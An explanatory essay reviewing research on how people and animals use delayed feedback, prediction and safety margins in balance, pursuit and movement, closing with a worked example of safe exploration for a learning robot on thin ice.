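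If somebody then flushes a toilet and the water becomes 4 degrees hotter, the bather will not feel it for a second, however good the model is. The predictor prevents the bather from correcting the same error twice, but it cannot shorten the wait before the bather first responds to an unexpected change.

A Smith predictor in its original form is unsuitable for a falling stick, because any small mismatch between the model and the real stick would keep growing. Researchers on stick balancing use a close relative that starts again from the latest sensory report at every moment:

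predicted present state = (state T seconds ago, carried forward by the laws of motion) + (effects of the commands issued since then)

If the model is perfect, the prediction equals the true present state, so the delay and the limit of 3gT²/4 drop out of the equations. Insperger and Milton simulated such a predictor with realistic limits on how fast the hand can move and how small a tilt the eye can detect. The simulated predictor could balance a stick about 6 cm long.

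The difference between plain feedback and a predictor is partly one of degree. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, point out that plain delayed feedback amounts to a predictor with a very poor model, in which the present is the same as the past. Responding to the stick's speed improves on this a little. As the stick gets close to the limit in the derivation above, the workable settings close in on p = a and d = aT, which makes the correction equal to

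a × [φ(t − T) + Tφ′(t − T)]

The part in brackets is the old angle plus the old speed multiplied by the delay, which is a straight-line estimate of the present angle. So even the "feedback" in this derivation contains a crude forecast, though it leaves out the balancer's own recent commands and how the stick speeds up as it falls.

### Do people beat the limit?

For *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (2016), Milton, Meyer and colleagues paid 66 students to practise balancing wooden sticks on a fingertip while seated. Six became experts. To measure the feedback delay, the experimenters had some of them wear glasses that went opaque for half a second, and timed the first corrective movement after their sight returned. The delay was 0.22 to 0.24 seconds in the three experts for whom the paper reports it. All six experts could balance sticks of 39 cm or more for four minutes.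 Two managed 32 cm, and nobody managed a stick shorter than 20 cm.

The two best performers did better than perfect delayed feedback would allow. Milton and colleagues conclude that experts probably use a predictor. If so, the gap between the 32 cm they achieved and the 6 cm possible with an ideal predictor would come from errors in the senses, the muscles and the internal model.

The margin is narrow, though. A limit of 32 cm corresponds to a delay of 0.21 seconds, so the result depends on a difference of about 20 ms. Other published estimates of the delay in fingertip balancing range from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, according to Yoshikawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) in *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, which would put the limit anywhere between 5 and 36 cm. But realistic errors in human feedback raise the limit for delayed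 feedback well above the ideal figure, so the experts' performance is more impressive than a margin of 7 cm suggests.

Some other strategies can also overcome the limit. Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018) report that a balancer who responds to the stick's angular acceleration as well as its angle and speed can tolerate a delay about 40% longer. That would halve the length of the shortest stick a person can balance, to about 20 cm. Milton and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy fits their measurements best, but they still prefer the predictor because human eyes are poor at detecting changes in acceleration. However, Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that people may sense acceleration by touch, and an expert balancing a stick on a fingertip can certainly feel the stick. Yoshikawa and colleagues instead propose intermittent control, in which the balancer switches corrections on and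 off and makes use of the moments when the stick is already moving back towards the vertical. Movement recordings often can't show which strategy a person is using. According to *Force accuracy rather than high stiffness is associated with faster learning*, a study of human balance, control with a forward model, plain feedback and intermittent control all produce very similar behaviour.

People don't seem to use a full predictor when they don't need one. Nagy and colleagues had 31 people balance a 90 cm stick on a cart that slid sideways along a track. Six had practised for 15 weeks and the rest were trying it for the first time. The researchers then looked for the settings at which each model best reproduced the movements of each person. Plain delayed feedback fitted both groups better than a predictor did, with a delay of about 190 ms. At that delay the limit is less than 30 cm, so a 90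 cm stick leaves plenty of room for ordinary feedback. (The predictor in this comparison had a perfect internal model, so the result doesn't rule out a rougher one.)

The quality of the senses matters too. In *The Critical Length is a Good Measure to Distinguish between Stick Balancing*, Nagy and Insperger (2023) had seven novices balance sticks on a track that ran either sideways or front to back. The shortest stick they could balance sideways was on average about half as long as the shortest they could balance front to back, where they had to judge depth. A formula that contains only the delay cannot explain this difference. Nagy and Insperger suggest that delayed feedback may be enough for sideways balancing, and that people may turn to prediction when they can't see the tilt well.

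### Recovering from a trip

A stick balancer can take several swings to get the stick under control, but an animal that catches its foot on a vine at full speed has to get the foot forward before its body hits the ground. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues simulated how long that foot movement takes in mammals weighing from 1 gram to 10 tonnes.

The model of the tripped leg is a pendulum that hangs from the shoulder. It has to swing forward from 15 degrees behind the vertical to 15 degrees in front, and stop there. The values for the limb's weight, muscle strength and sensorimotor delay come from published measurements across species. In a second task, which tests posture, a push sends the whole body forward, and muscles at the ankles have to bring it back upright. The model for this is an upside-down pendulum with all of the animal's weight at the top.

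The researchers gave each animal two controllers:

- The feedback controller applies a force that depends on the limb's position and speed one delay ago, up to the maximum the muscles can produce. A computer search found the settings that brought the limb to within 2% of its target soonest without overshooting.
- The feedforward controller applies the muscles' full force in one direction and then, at a moment calculated in advance, full force in the other direction, so that the limb comes to rest exactly on target. No controller could make the movement faster with the same muscles.

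In a simplified model without gravity, even unlimited muscle force could not make feedback settle in less than 7.09 times the delay. Any harder push would have caused an overshoot, as in the shower. In the more detailed models, settling took 6.4 times the delay for the swinging leg and 7.7 times for posture. For animals of nearly every size, the delay limited feedback before muscle strength did.

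The table compares these times with the time the animal has. For the leg, that is how long the forward swing of a stride lasts at top sprinting speed. For posture, it is the time an object takes to fall the length of the animal's legs. The 5-tonne rows are calculated from the study's scaling formulas.

| Task and body mass | Time available | Feedforward | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg swing, 1 kg | 148 ms | 62 ms | 199 ms |
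| Leg swing, 5 tonnes | about 630 ms | about 480 ms | about 1,190 ms |
| Posture, 1 kg | 182 ms | 95 ms | 239 ms |
| Posture, 5 tonnes | about 920 ms | about 1,030 ms | about 1,560 ms |

Feedback was too slow in both tasks at every size. Feedforward control was fast enough for the leg task at every size, but too slow for the posture task in the largest animals, where even a perfectly prepared reaction to the push would come too late.

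The exact numbers depend on choices Mohamed Thangal and colleagues made. If the limb only has to get within 4% of its target, feedback in the 1 kg animal speeds up by 8%, to about 183 ms, which is still too slow. The size of the disturbance matters more. Feedforward control takes longer when the limb has further to go, while feedback control takes about the same time. With a harder push, feedforward control would therefore have been too slow for smaller animals as well, and with a gentler one it might have been fast enough for the elephant. The posture model also balances the animal on a single pivot, whereas a real elephant has four feet planted well apart.

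The feedforward response in this study is prepared in advance but starts only after the trip. In the 1 kg animal, half of the 62 ms passes before the muscles first produce force. An animal that expected the vine could save that time too. No animal could match the idealized feedforward controller, because it requires exact knowledge of the body and the disturbance, and muscles that switch instantly between full force in opposite directions.

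The comparison also puts feedback at a disadvantage because the feedback controller had no predictor. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues assumed that the simple connections in the spinal cord do not compute predictions, and they acknowledge that feedback with a Smith predictor could also use the muscles' full force. So the study is evidence that feedback without a predictor is too slow, but it provides little evidence about feedback with one. They cite experiments in which people on a robotic balance simulator learned to stand with an extra 400 ms of delay, on top of the body's own 100 to 160 ms. As a rough comparison, the stick formula with a total delay of 500 ms gives a minimum height of 1.84 m, which is taller than most people.

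### Responses that need no nerves

The simulations also left out the springiness of real bodies. A tense muscle immediately resists being stretched, like a spring or shock absorber. Researchers call these passive mechanical responses "preflexes" because they act before any reflex could. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues describe experiments in which cockroaches received a sudden sideways push. The force of their legs against the ground peaked far sooner than a nerve signal could have produced it. When running guinea fowl meet an obstacle, the leg joints near the body keep their usual rhythm, while those near the foot give way and spring back mechanically.

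A springy leg is an alternative to prediction, at least while the disturbance is happening, because it responds to a bump without a forecast. But animals can often adjust how springy their legs are in advance, and that may take a forecast. For example, people who run or hop onto a surface of a different stiffness adjust their leg stiffness before they land, if they know the change is coming. A walker on ice could instead keep their joints stiff all the time by tensing opposing muscles. This avoids the instability that delayed feedback causes, but *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task* notes that it uses a lot of energy.

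Passive responses probably help small animals most. Their limbs are heavily damped, so they come to rest without swinging back and forth, and a slightly wrong command does little harm. Large animals' limbs have less damping and tend to overshoot. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues suggest that large animals may therefore depend more on feedback, perhaps combined with an internal model that makes up for the delay. A spring can also absorb a bump, but it can't move a tripped foot to a new place in front of the body.

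### Forecasting and feedback together

Chasing prey is a good test of whether animals combine prediction with feedback, because the prey can change course at any moment. In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) projected a small dark dot onto a screen above a tank of young rainbow trout, which swam up to eat it. When a fish was a few centimetres away, the dot abruptly turned by 26 to 45 degrees, and in some trials it turned back 50 ms later. The fish began to respond after about 42 ms. They came within 1.5 cm of the dot, close enough to catch real prey, in about 92% of 112 trials.

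The researchers then simulated each chase with different steering rules, using the real fish's starting position and speed. Under one widely used feedback rule, the fish turns in proportion to how fast it saw the direction to the prey changing 42 ms earlier. When the response was weak, the simulated fish reacted too little to the dot's turn. When it was strong, the fish overcorrected and lost control. At strengths in between, it still caught the dot less often than the real trout did. Extending the recent change in direction forward by 42 ms helped only slightly.

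A rule that made two separate forecasts did much better:

predicted position of the prey relative to the fish = position seen 42 ms ago + (the prey's movement since, if it kept its speed and course) − (the fish's own movement since)

The fish then turns towards the predicted position. This is still feedback control, because each new glimpse of the prey corrects the forecast. It resembles the predictor for stick balancing, which accounts for commands already issued much as the fish accounts for its own movement. Simulated fish using this rule missed by about the same distance as real fish, and the rule worked well over a wide range of response strengths. Martin and colleagues think that forecasting the fish's movement and the prey's separately helps because a fish can predict its own movement much better.

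A match between simulated and real paths is only indirect evidence of what happens in a trout's brain, and Martin and colleagues can be sure only that at least seven different fish took part. But the dot's sudden turns make this a harder test than earlier studies with smoothly moving targets. On a smooth path, old information is nearly as good as a forecast, so the two kinds of rule are difficult to tell apart.

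In simulations, the fish missed more often when its forecasts reached well beyond the 42 ms delay, because those forecasts steered it away from a collision course in the last moments of the chase.

In the simulations, the best moment for prey to dodge depends on how the predator steers. If the predator uses only delayed feedback, the best moment is about two delays before the collision, or roughly 84 ms when the predator is a trout. If the predator forecasts, dodging that early fails because the predator has time to correct its course. The prey then does best to dodge about one delay before the collision, though it escapes by a smaller distance. In those last 42 ms, the trout is acting on a forecast that the prey will keep going straight, and it could respond in time only if it expected the turn.

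## When people and animals switch to anticipation

Three changes might lead an animal or a person to start preparing for a disturbance. Feedback may become too slow for the task, as it does for a trout in the last moments of a chase. The disturbance may become predictable, because it has happened before or someone has given a warning. Or failure may become more harmful.

Learners have reason to prepare when they would have little time to correct an error or when the error would do serious harm, but they can only know what to prepare for if the disturbance is predictable. A walker who finds that the path ahead runs along a cliff has a new reason to be careful, but no new information about where the path is slippery. If feedback were quick and errors did little harm, a learner could rely on feedback to correct for even a predictable disturbance.

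The argument about irreversible errors is mostly about how much harm they do. The ideal experiment would make failure more harmful, keep everything else the same, and test whether people start to predict. Few experiments do this. The work on sticks and tripping limbs shows when delayed feedback arrives too late, but most experiments on anticipation don't change the time available to respond. Instead, they repeat a disturbance so that it becomes predictable.

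### Learning from repeated slips

Wang, Pai and Bhatt (2022), in *Neuromuscular mechanisms of motor adaptation to repeated gait-slip perturbations in older adults*, had 30 healthy people with an average age of 73 walk along a 7 m walkway in a safety harness. A hidden platform under the right foot could slide up to 90 cm when a computer released it. The experimenters told the walkers only that a slip might occur.

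On the first slip, all 30 lost their balance, meaning that the foot they put down to save themselves landed behind the foot that was sliding. On slips 6 to 8, nobody did. (Losing balance in this sense is not the same as falling. In earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite, 50–60% of people fell at first, and five to eight slips brought this down to zero.)

The platform could slide as freely on the eighth slip as on the first, but its average slide shrank from 67 cm to 8 cm and its top speed fell from 2.1 to 0.4 metres per second. This happened because people now put their foot down differently. Recordings showed that some muscles had begun to act before the slip started, including a calf muscle that helps the foot land flat and two muscles that stiffen the knee. Wang and colleagues conclude that people shifted from relying on feedback to relying on feedforward control.

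People still had to react to feedback during the slip, but preparing for it made reacting easier. On the first slip, the left foot was in the air for 0.13 seconds and landed only a third of a second after the right. By slips 6 to 8, it landed 0.6 seconds after the right. The slip was gentler, so people no longer had to rush the step.

It is less clear what they were predicting. The first eight slips came in a row, so anyone could guess that another was coming. In the last block, the experimenters mixed eight slips with seven ordinary walks, so each walk had about an even chance of a slip, yet nobody lost their balance on the final three slips. People therefore didn't need an accurate forecast of each slip. They had found a way of walking that works on both sliding and firm floors. This is closer to keeping a safety margin against a known hazard than to predicting a particular event.

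Such a margin can last a long time. Beringer, Nussbaum and Madigan (2014), in *Temporal Changes in the Required Shoe-Floor Friction when Walking*, measured how much friction a person needs from the floor to walk without slipping. This is the horizontal force of the foot divided by the vertical force, early in the step, when a slip is most likely to lead to a fall. The 36 young men in the main experiment needed 0.202 on average. While the men sat with their backs turned, the experimenters rolled vegetable oil onto the floor. After the men had slipped once and the floor was clean again, they needed an average of 0.178, which is 12% less. The figure fell for all but one of them.

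Each man returned once, between 1 and 12 weeks later. Their walking had become closer to normal but was still measurably more cautious at 12 weeks, when only five of them returned. In a second experiment with ten men, at least 50 further walks on a clean floor did not undo the effect.

The experimenters had warned the men from the start that a slip could happen on any walk. The warning may well have had some effect, since people in pilot tests slowed down when they heard it, which is why the experimenters then fixed the walking speed. But one real slip changed the men's walking further, which suggests that a learner can't get all its predictions second-hand. The men learned from the slip both that this floor could be slippery and what slipping on it felt like, so the results can't separate the effect of new information from that of a new sense of how bad a slip is.

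### Leaning into a pull

In *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning*, Babič, Kunavar and colleagues (2025) considered standing up from a squat a good test of planning because a person can't easily pause halfway to think. They attached 20 people to a machine that pulled them backwards as they stood up, and pulled harder the faster they rose. A trial counted as a failure if the person had to step back to avoid falling.

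Nobody succeeded on the first try. People failed about 6 times before their first success, and about 24 times in total before completing the required 60 successes. They learned to lean forward against a pull they had not yet felt.

To find out how much of this lean was planned, Babič and colleagues looked separately at the first 5% of the movement, when the body had risen only about 2.5 cm and feedback had not had time to change its path. The lean in this phase grew during the early trials and levelled off after about 34 trials, but the path of the whole movement kept changing until about trial 51. So people settled the plan first and refined the rest of the movement later.

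After the sixtieth success, the experimenters secretly switched off the pull for one trial. All 20 people failed to stand up without stepping, because they leaned to counter a pull that wasn't there. This is good evidence that they were anticipating the pull, since a person relying on feedback alone would not have leaned without it.

Babič and colleagues also propose that people switch between moving more safely after a failure and saving effort after a success. To test this, they measured the area between the path of the body's centre of mass and a straight line. This area is larger when a person leans further forward. In the successful trial after a failure, the area was about 26 cm² larger than in the last success before the failure. Between two successes in a row, it shrank by about 1.5 cm², but a change that small could easily have been chance. The data therefore support the shift towards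 safety but only weakly suggest a return to saving effort.

Even the move towards safety can be explained more simply as error correction. A person who has just toppled backwards has learned that they leaned too little, so they would lean further next time whether or not they cared about getting hurt. Failures were also most common early on, when everybody was increasing their lean anyway. The experimenters never varied how serious the consequences of a failure were, so they didn't really test whether people had a safety goal, although the results are consistent with one.

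### The same task, higher up

Experimenters can raise a surface higher off the ground to make a fall seem more dangerous without changing the mechanics of balance. *Effects of height-induced postural threat on static and dynamic balance performance* (Wissmann, Muehlbauer and Hill, 2025) combined the results of 25 such studies, with a total of 877 healthy participants. The platforms in the standing studies were between 5 cm and 3.2 m high.

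Wissmann and colleagues express each change in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread, to compare studies that used different measurements. At height, the frequency of people's sway rose by 1.06 standard deviations, a large change, while the size of the sway fell by only 0.20. People also walked 1.33 standard deviations more slowly, and they slowed more when the walking task was harder.

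We would expect someone who has stiffened their ankles to make quick, small sways. Children aged 6 to 12 did not show this pattern. If anything, they swayed further at height, and no faster. The studies' results differ a lot, so Wissmann and colleagues advise caution about all these figures.

Stiffening the ankles and walking slowly don't require much of a predictive model. A person on a high platform has to know that a fall would hurt, but not which way they are about to tip. Walking slowly probably also leaves more time for feedback in each step. If so, people respond to the threat of a more harmful fall partly by making the task one that feedback can manage. This doesn't always make them safer, and Wissmann and colleagues mention evidence that fear-related changes can increase the risk of falling. The danger also doesn't need to be real, since participants in both of the 3.2 m studies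 wore a harness.

A more direct test is whether height changes a movement that people already prepare for. Raising the arms quickly disturbs balance, and muscles in the legs and trunk normally act just beforehand to counter this. In *Standing on Elevated Platform Changes Postural Reactive Responses during Arm Movement* (Mochizuki, Pennone and colleagues, 2024), eight young women raised a 2 kg dumbbell in each hand as fast as they could. They did this on the ground and on a platform 1 m high and half a metre square, with their eyes open and closed.

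The muscles started to act at about the same time in every condition, and their average activity was also about the same. Some muscles worked harder at height, including one in the calf and one at the front of the thigh, while an abdominal muscle worked less. It is impossible to tell whether the preparation as a whole became stronger, because the paper's abstract reports that anticipatory activity rose on the platform and its discussion reports that it fell. The study had eight participants, too few to rely on either result. Height may have had little effect because people who raise their own arms know exactly when the disturbance will come, so the participants were already preparing for it on the ground.

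### Aiming beside a penalty

Experimenters can use points to set the penalty for an error exactly. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy did this in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (2003). Participants had less than a second to touch a small green circle on a screen, which earned them points. A red circle partly overlapped it, and participants who touched the red one lost either no points, as many as the green one earned, or five times as many. Fast pointing is inaccurate, so someone who aimed at the centre of the green circle would often hit the red one as well. Participants shifted their aim away from the red circle, and did so more when the penalty was higher. Their winnings came close to the most that anyone with their accuracy could have earned.

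A simplified version of the task shows how the best point of aim depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose hitting a target strip of width w earns R points, hitting the penalty area along one side loses P points, and landing beyond the other side scores nothing. The finger lands around the point of aim in a bell-shaped scatter with standard deviation σ.

1. Moving the aim slightly away from the penalty area makes a penalty less likely, and an overshoot past the far edge more likely.

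2. Each landing that moves from the penalty area into the target is worth R + P points, since it gains R and avoids losing P. Each landing that moves off the far edge costs R points. At the best aim point, these two effects balance:

   (R + P) × (density of landings at the penalty border) = R × (density of landings at the far edge)

3. Putting the formula for the bell curve into both sides and solving gives

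   best distance from the penalty border = w/2 + (σ²/w) × ln(1 + P/R)

For a strip 18 mm wide that earns 100 points, the best distances are:

| Scatter of the finger (σ) | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mm | 9.0 mm | 9.6 mm | 10.6 mm |
| 8 mm | 9.0 mm | 11.5 mm | 15.4 mm |

The term after w/2 is a safety margin, and the penalty affects it only in combination with the scatter. Someone whose finger always landed exactly on the point of aim could ignore the penalty, however large. For a fairly steady hand, raising the penalty from 100 to 500 points moves the best aim by 1 mm, whereas doubling the scatter at the higher penalty moves it by almost 5 mm. So to work out how much margin to leave, a learner needs to predict its own inaccuracy as well as know the penalty.

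Later experiments suggest that people do this less well. Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, note that researchers still disagree about whether people can plan in this way. They had 120 people make quick eye movements to a bar on a screen. Looking at one half of the bar earned points, and looking at the other half lost them. Both amounts grew towards the middle, and the penalties were twice the size of the rewards. The best strategy was therefore to aim for the rewarded half, near the middle but far enough away that a small error would not land on the penalized half.

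In the second half of the experiment, Wolf and colleagues added random errors to the results that they showed people, as if their eyes had become less accurate. People responded by aiming an average of 0.09 degrees of visual angle further from the penalty. The best shift would have been between 0.24 and 0.28 degrees, so they moved their aim only about a third as far as they should have. The experimenters had told them that a different method was now measuring where they looked, and some people may have shifted less because they blamed the method for the errors.

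Some groups saw where their eyes had landed and others saw their score, either after each movement or as a summary of the last 30. Those who saw their score after every movement did best, even though a summary should make it easier for people to judge their own scatter. This is a problem for a learner facing irreversible errors, because it can't learn by taking one penalty after another. Even the best group leaned towards risk, with about 47% of their movements landing on the risky side of the best region and 23% on the cautious side.

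Participants in other studies have made the same kind of error. In *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, all seven groups at first took more risk than was best for their score, and those who kept practising alone were still doing so at the end. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, children aged 6 to 11 aimed too close to a penalty circle, though the error shrank with age. In all these tasks, participants lost points for a bad result. People might leave wider margins next to a real drop, as the slow walkers on high platforms seem to do, but we can't infer that from how people behave in a game.

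### How hard to hold a cup

People usually hold an object with 10% to 40% more force than it takes to stop it slipping, which gives them a safety margin (Zangrandi et al., 2021, *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*). They also adjust this force in advance, for instance by gripping a cup more tightly while somebody pours water into it. When people move an object up and down, their grip force peaks just before the load does, and *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* uses the gap between the two peaks to measure how well the cerebellum predicts.

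Researchers long assumed that the margin was a fixed fraction of the expected load, like the safety factor in a bridge. Alkis Hadjiosif and Maurice Smith challenged this in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability* (2015), which Neuroscience News describes. They found that the margin grows with the variability of the load. Grip force was three times as sensitive to the standard deviation of the load as to its expected value, so people behave roughly as if they were preparing for

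expected load + 3 × standard deviation of the load

If loads follow a bell curve, they exceed this value about one time in 740. The rule keeps the risk of a slip the same whether the load is steady or erratic. A margin set as a fixed fraction would make the grip firmer than needed on a familiar glass and too weak on an unfamiliar one.

Under this rule, people can grip a box harder after learning that it is lighter than they expected. Suppose someone expects a box to weigh 10 newtons (N), with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, and prepares for 11.5 N. The box weighs only 4 N. They lower their expectation, say to 8 N, but they also become less certain, so the standard deviation rises to 2 N. On the next lift they prepare for 14 N and grip harder than before. Hadjiosif and Smith looked for this pattern and found it. Participants relaxed their grip only after repeated lifts had reduced their uncertainty.

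These experiments varied how predictable the load was, but not how serious it would be to drop the object. A risk of about one slip in 740 is sensible for someone holding a beer can but would be reckless for a climber gripping a rock face, and the experiments don't show how far the factor of 3 would rise for the climber.

People may also tighten their grip to move the hand more precisely, not only to prevent slips. Takagi, Kambara and Koike (2019) argue this in *Increase in Grasp Force Reflects a Desire to Improve Movement Precision*. Their participants increased their grip most along the part of a reach where the hand strayed furthest, and did so in advance rather than in reaction to a force. If they are right, people grip tighter in unpredictable settings partly to guard against slipping and partly to steady the hand, and in both cases a prediction determines when they do it.

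Higher stakes can make people stiffer and slower, as on the platforms, or make them leave a wider safety margin, as beside the red circle. None of these experiments shows that higher stakes alone make people build a better predictive model. In the pointing tasks, the penalty changed how people used a prediction they already had. On the platforms, people knew little about what might upset their balance, and the higher stakes produced a general precaution that would help at least somewhat against many kinds of disturbance.

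### Leaping from an unfamiliar branch

A squirrel can't go back to the branch once it has jumped, so it has to choose beforehand where to take off, how fast and in which direction. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling* (Hunt, Jinn and colleagues, 2021), free-ranging fox squirrels leapt from artificial branches towards a narrow perch. A squirrel that walks further out has a shorter gap to cross, but the branch bends more there and absorbs more of the push. The branches were all equally thick so that the squirrels couldn't judge by eye how much each one would bend.

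On bendier branches, the squirrels took off earlier and accepted a longer jump, sometimes of more than three body lengths. The model that best fitted their choices gave branch bending about six times as much weight as gap length. The squirrels were therefore choosing in advance a place where a good take-off was likely, not just reacting to a bad one.

Hunt and colleagues then had five squirrels leap from a thin steel beam nearly three times as bendy as any spot they had leapt from before. Their first landings were off by up to half a body length, mostly because they came in too low. They improved over five attempts, mostly by changing their take-off speed. None fell. Squirrels that came in low caught the perch and swung underneath it, and those that came in high swung over the top.

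In a third experiment, the squirrels surprised the researchers by using the wall of the apparatus. On longer jumps, they rolled towards it in flight and pushed against it with their feet before landing. They did this on nearly all 1 m leaps and never on half-metre leaps. Squirrels that reached the wall faster lost more speed there, so the push let them correct a jump midway, which they could not otherwise have done.

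The squirrels based each leap on a prediction, and some of their predictions about the steel beam were poor. They could still learn by trial and error because they could recover from a bad landing. An error in a leap can therefore be reversible even when the leap itself is not. The squirrels must have acquired these recovery skills somehow, but they were free-ranging adults, and how much they had practiced is unknown. Any squirrel killed by an earlier mistake would also be missing from the sample.

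### Defences that come before experience

A mouse attacked by an owl may not get a second chance to escape. The psychologist Robert Bolles made this point central to *Species-Specific Defense Reactions and Avoidance Learning* (1970), which challenged the standard theory that animals in the wild learn to avoid danger much as laboratory rats learn to avoid electric shocks. The rats get a warning before each shock, and after enough repetitions they act on the warning. Bolles argued that owls don't give mice a reliable warning before they strike, and that a mouse wouldn't survive enough attacks to learn from them.

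Bolles concluded that the defences that keep animals alive must be largely innate. When something new or sudden happens, a rat freezes, flees or fights without first learning that it is dangerous. Laboratory results supported this. Rats learn within a few trials to avoid a shock by running away or jumping out of a box. Teaching them to avoid the same shock by pressing a lever can take hundreds of trials, and some never learn it. If rats learned avoidance by ordinary trial and error, the lever should not be so much harder. Bolles argued that rats quickly learn only responses that resemble what they would have done anyway.

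Parts of Bolles's theory did not last. He suggested that punishment suppresses the defences that fail, leaving the one that works, but later research, some of it his own, suggested that freezing hardly responds to its consequences. Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester argued in 1988 that the choice of defence depends on how close the predator seems to be. A rat freezes when the predator is some way off, and suddenly flees or fights when contact is imminent. Inheritance has a larger role in this account than in Bolles's, at least in the choice between defences.

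Other evidence suggests that inherited fear plays a smaller role. Attacks often fail, so a prey animal may well survive several and learn from them. Animals can also learn from each other's fear. In a series of experiments in the 1980s, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory showed little fear of snakes until they watched another monkey react to one with alarm. They learned this fear without being bitten. Cook and Mineka then edited videos so that the other monkey seemed just as frightened of flowers, but the monkeys that watched these did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys seem to have inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes but not of flowers.

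Innate defences raise a difficulty for the claim that avoiding a fatal error requires prediction. A mouse that freezes at a moving shadow may have no idea what an owl is or what would happen if it ran. It has a good policy but perhaps no predictive model. The policy does contain knowledge about owls, because over generations the mice that behaved differently left fewer descendants. But the individual doesn't always have to foresee the error if trial and error across a population has already found the right response. Such a policy is also tied to past dangers, so rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog from a fox but not from a car.

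An inherited fear can also stop an animal from learning that something is harmless. *Inflexible anxieties*, a plain-language summary of research by Mahajan and colleagues, describes how fear can make an animal withdraw when careful action might bring a greater reward. Researchers had often treated the strength of this automatic fear as fixed. Mahajan and colleagues found that an agent balances safety and efficiency better if fear has more influence when outcomes are uncertain, and less as the agent learns what to expect. An innate defence of this kind protects an animal until it can predict outcomes for itself.

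### Failing first

In most of these experiments, people and animals prepared for a disturbance only after it had already caught them out.

| Study | What the experimenters changed | How people or animals prepared | Did they fail first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Repeated the slips | Flatter foot, stiffer knee | Yes, in a harness |
| Beringer and colleagues | Caused one slip | A walk that needs less friction | Yes, in a harness |
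| Babič and colleagues | Repeated the pull | A forward lean | Yes, but could step back |
| Hunt and colleagues | Made the beam bendier | A different take-off speed | Yes, but could rescue the landing |
| Wissmann and colleagues | Raised the platform | Stiffer stance, slower walk | No |
| Trommershäuser and colleagues | Raised the penalty | An aim further from the penalty | Only in practice, where misses were free |

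At face value, these experiments show that trial and error works well, so it is fair to question how they support the argument about irreversible errors. The people in them learned to predict by failing, in one case about two dozen times each.

Part of the answer is that the experimenters had limited the harm from failure. The walkers wore harnesses because the experimenters foresaw falls that the walkers didn't, much as parents foresee falls that toddlers don't. No ethics committee would approve a study in which a participant's first error could be fatal. Laboratory studies can therefore observe only the anticipation that people learn from survivable errors, and their results don't show how common that kind is outside the laboratory.

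This answer keeps the argument from being refuted but gives it little support. The slip experiments do show that people can learn to prepare from errors they make while protected, but they leave open whether the lesson holds without the protection. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that repeated slips reduce falls over the longer term, but those falls were in a laboratory.

The last two rows of the table are more helpful, because those people changed their behaviour before the costly failure had happened. The change was crude on the platforms but precise in the pointing experiments. Participants in the pointing experiments had practised on targets without a penalty, and when the penalties appeared, their aim shifted with little sign of gradual learning. They had learned their own scatter from misses that cost nothing, and the experimenters had told them how much an error would now cost. According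 to the argument, a learner needs this combination of safe practice and advance knowledge of the penalty, although here only a small sum of money was at stake.

Telling people about a change is not always enough for them to adjust to it immediately. At the end of the experiment with the backward pull, Babič and colleagues switched the pull off again, this time telling participants. People leaned less at the start of the movement than they had on the surprise trial, but most still couldn't stand up without stepping. On average, the planned opening of the movement took about 7 more trials to return to normal, and the movement as a whole took about 12.

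## How a learner can explore without a fatal error

Unlike the people in the pointing experiments, a robot that learns in the real world often can't practise where misses do no harm. Its model is poor at first, so it needs data. It can collect data only by acting, and some of the actions it hasn't tried could wreck it.

Most methods of safe exploration deal with this in the same way:

1. The learner starts in a small region that it already has good reason to consider safe.
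2. It uses a predictive model to work out what could happen just outside the region.
3. It goes there only if every outcome that the model allows is safe.
4. It updates the model with what it observes and returns to step 2.

Someone walking out onto a frozen lake with a drill might do the same. They drill at the bank to check the ice's thickness, reason that the ice a short step further out can't be much thinner, take the step, and drill again.

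### Half a metre, then less

Suppose the drill gives the walker a number for how safe the ice is. The ice holds wherever the number is zero or more. At a distance of x metres from the bank, the true number is 1 − 0.8x, so the ice holds up to 1.25 m. The walker doesn't know this formula and can measure only where they stand. They assume that the number changes by at most 2 per metre. (Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant.) This gives the walker a guarantee about ice they have not yet stood on:

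guaranteed safety = safety measured here − 2 × distance from here

The walker may go as far as this stays at zero or above, which is half the measured number in metres.

| Standing at | Measured safety | Longest permitted step | May go to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.36 | 0.18 m | 0.98 m |
| 0.98 m | 0.216 | 0.108 m | 1.088 m |

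Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to the true edge, so the walker keeps getting closer without ever reaching it. After ten steps, the walker is within a centimetre of the edge.

If the walker had assumed too high a limit, such as 8 per metre, they would still have been safe, but each step would have covered only 10% of the remaining distance and they would have needed 46 steps to get as close. If they had assumed too low a limit, such as 0.5 per metre, their first permitted step would have taken them to 2 m, where the true number is −0.6, and they would have fallen through.

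A cautious walker might notice the second mistake. If they moved only 10 cm at first, they would see the number drop from 1 to 0.92. That is a rate of 0.8 per metre, which is faster than they had thought possible. But this works only if the ice near the bank is typical. If the ice thinned slowly for the first metre and quickly after that, small steps near the bank would seem to confirm the wrong assumption.

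Inaccurate measurements also limit how far the walker can go. If each reading could be off by 0.1, the walker has to subtract 0.1 from it to be safe. Even if every reading turns out to be exact, the walker will never get past 1.125 m.

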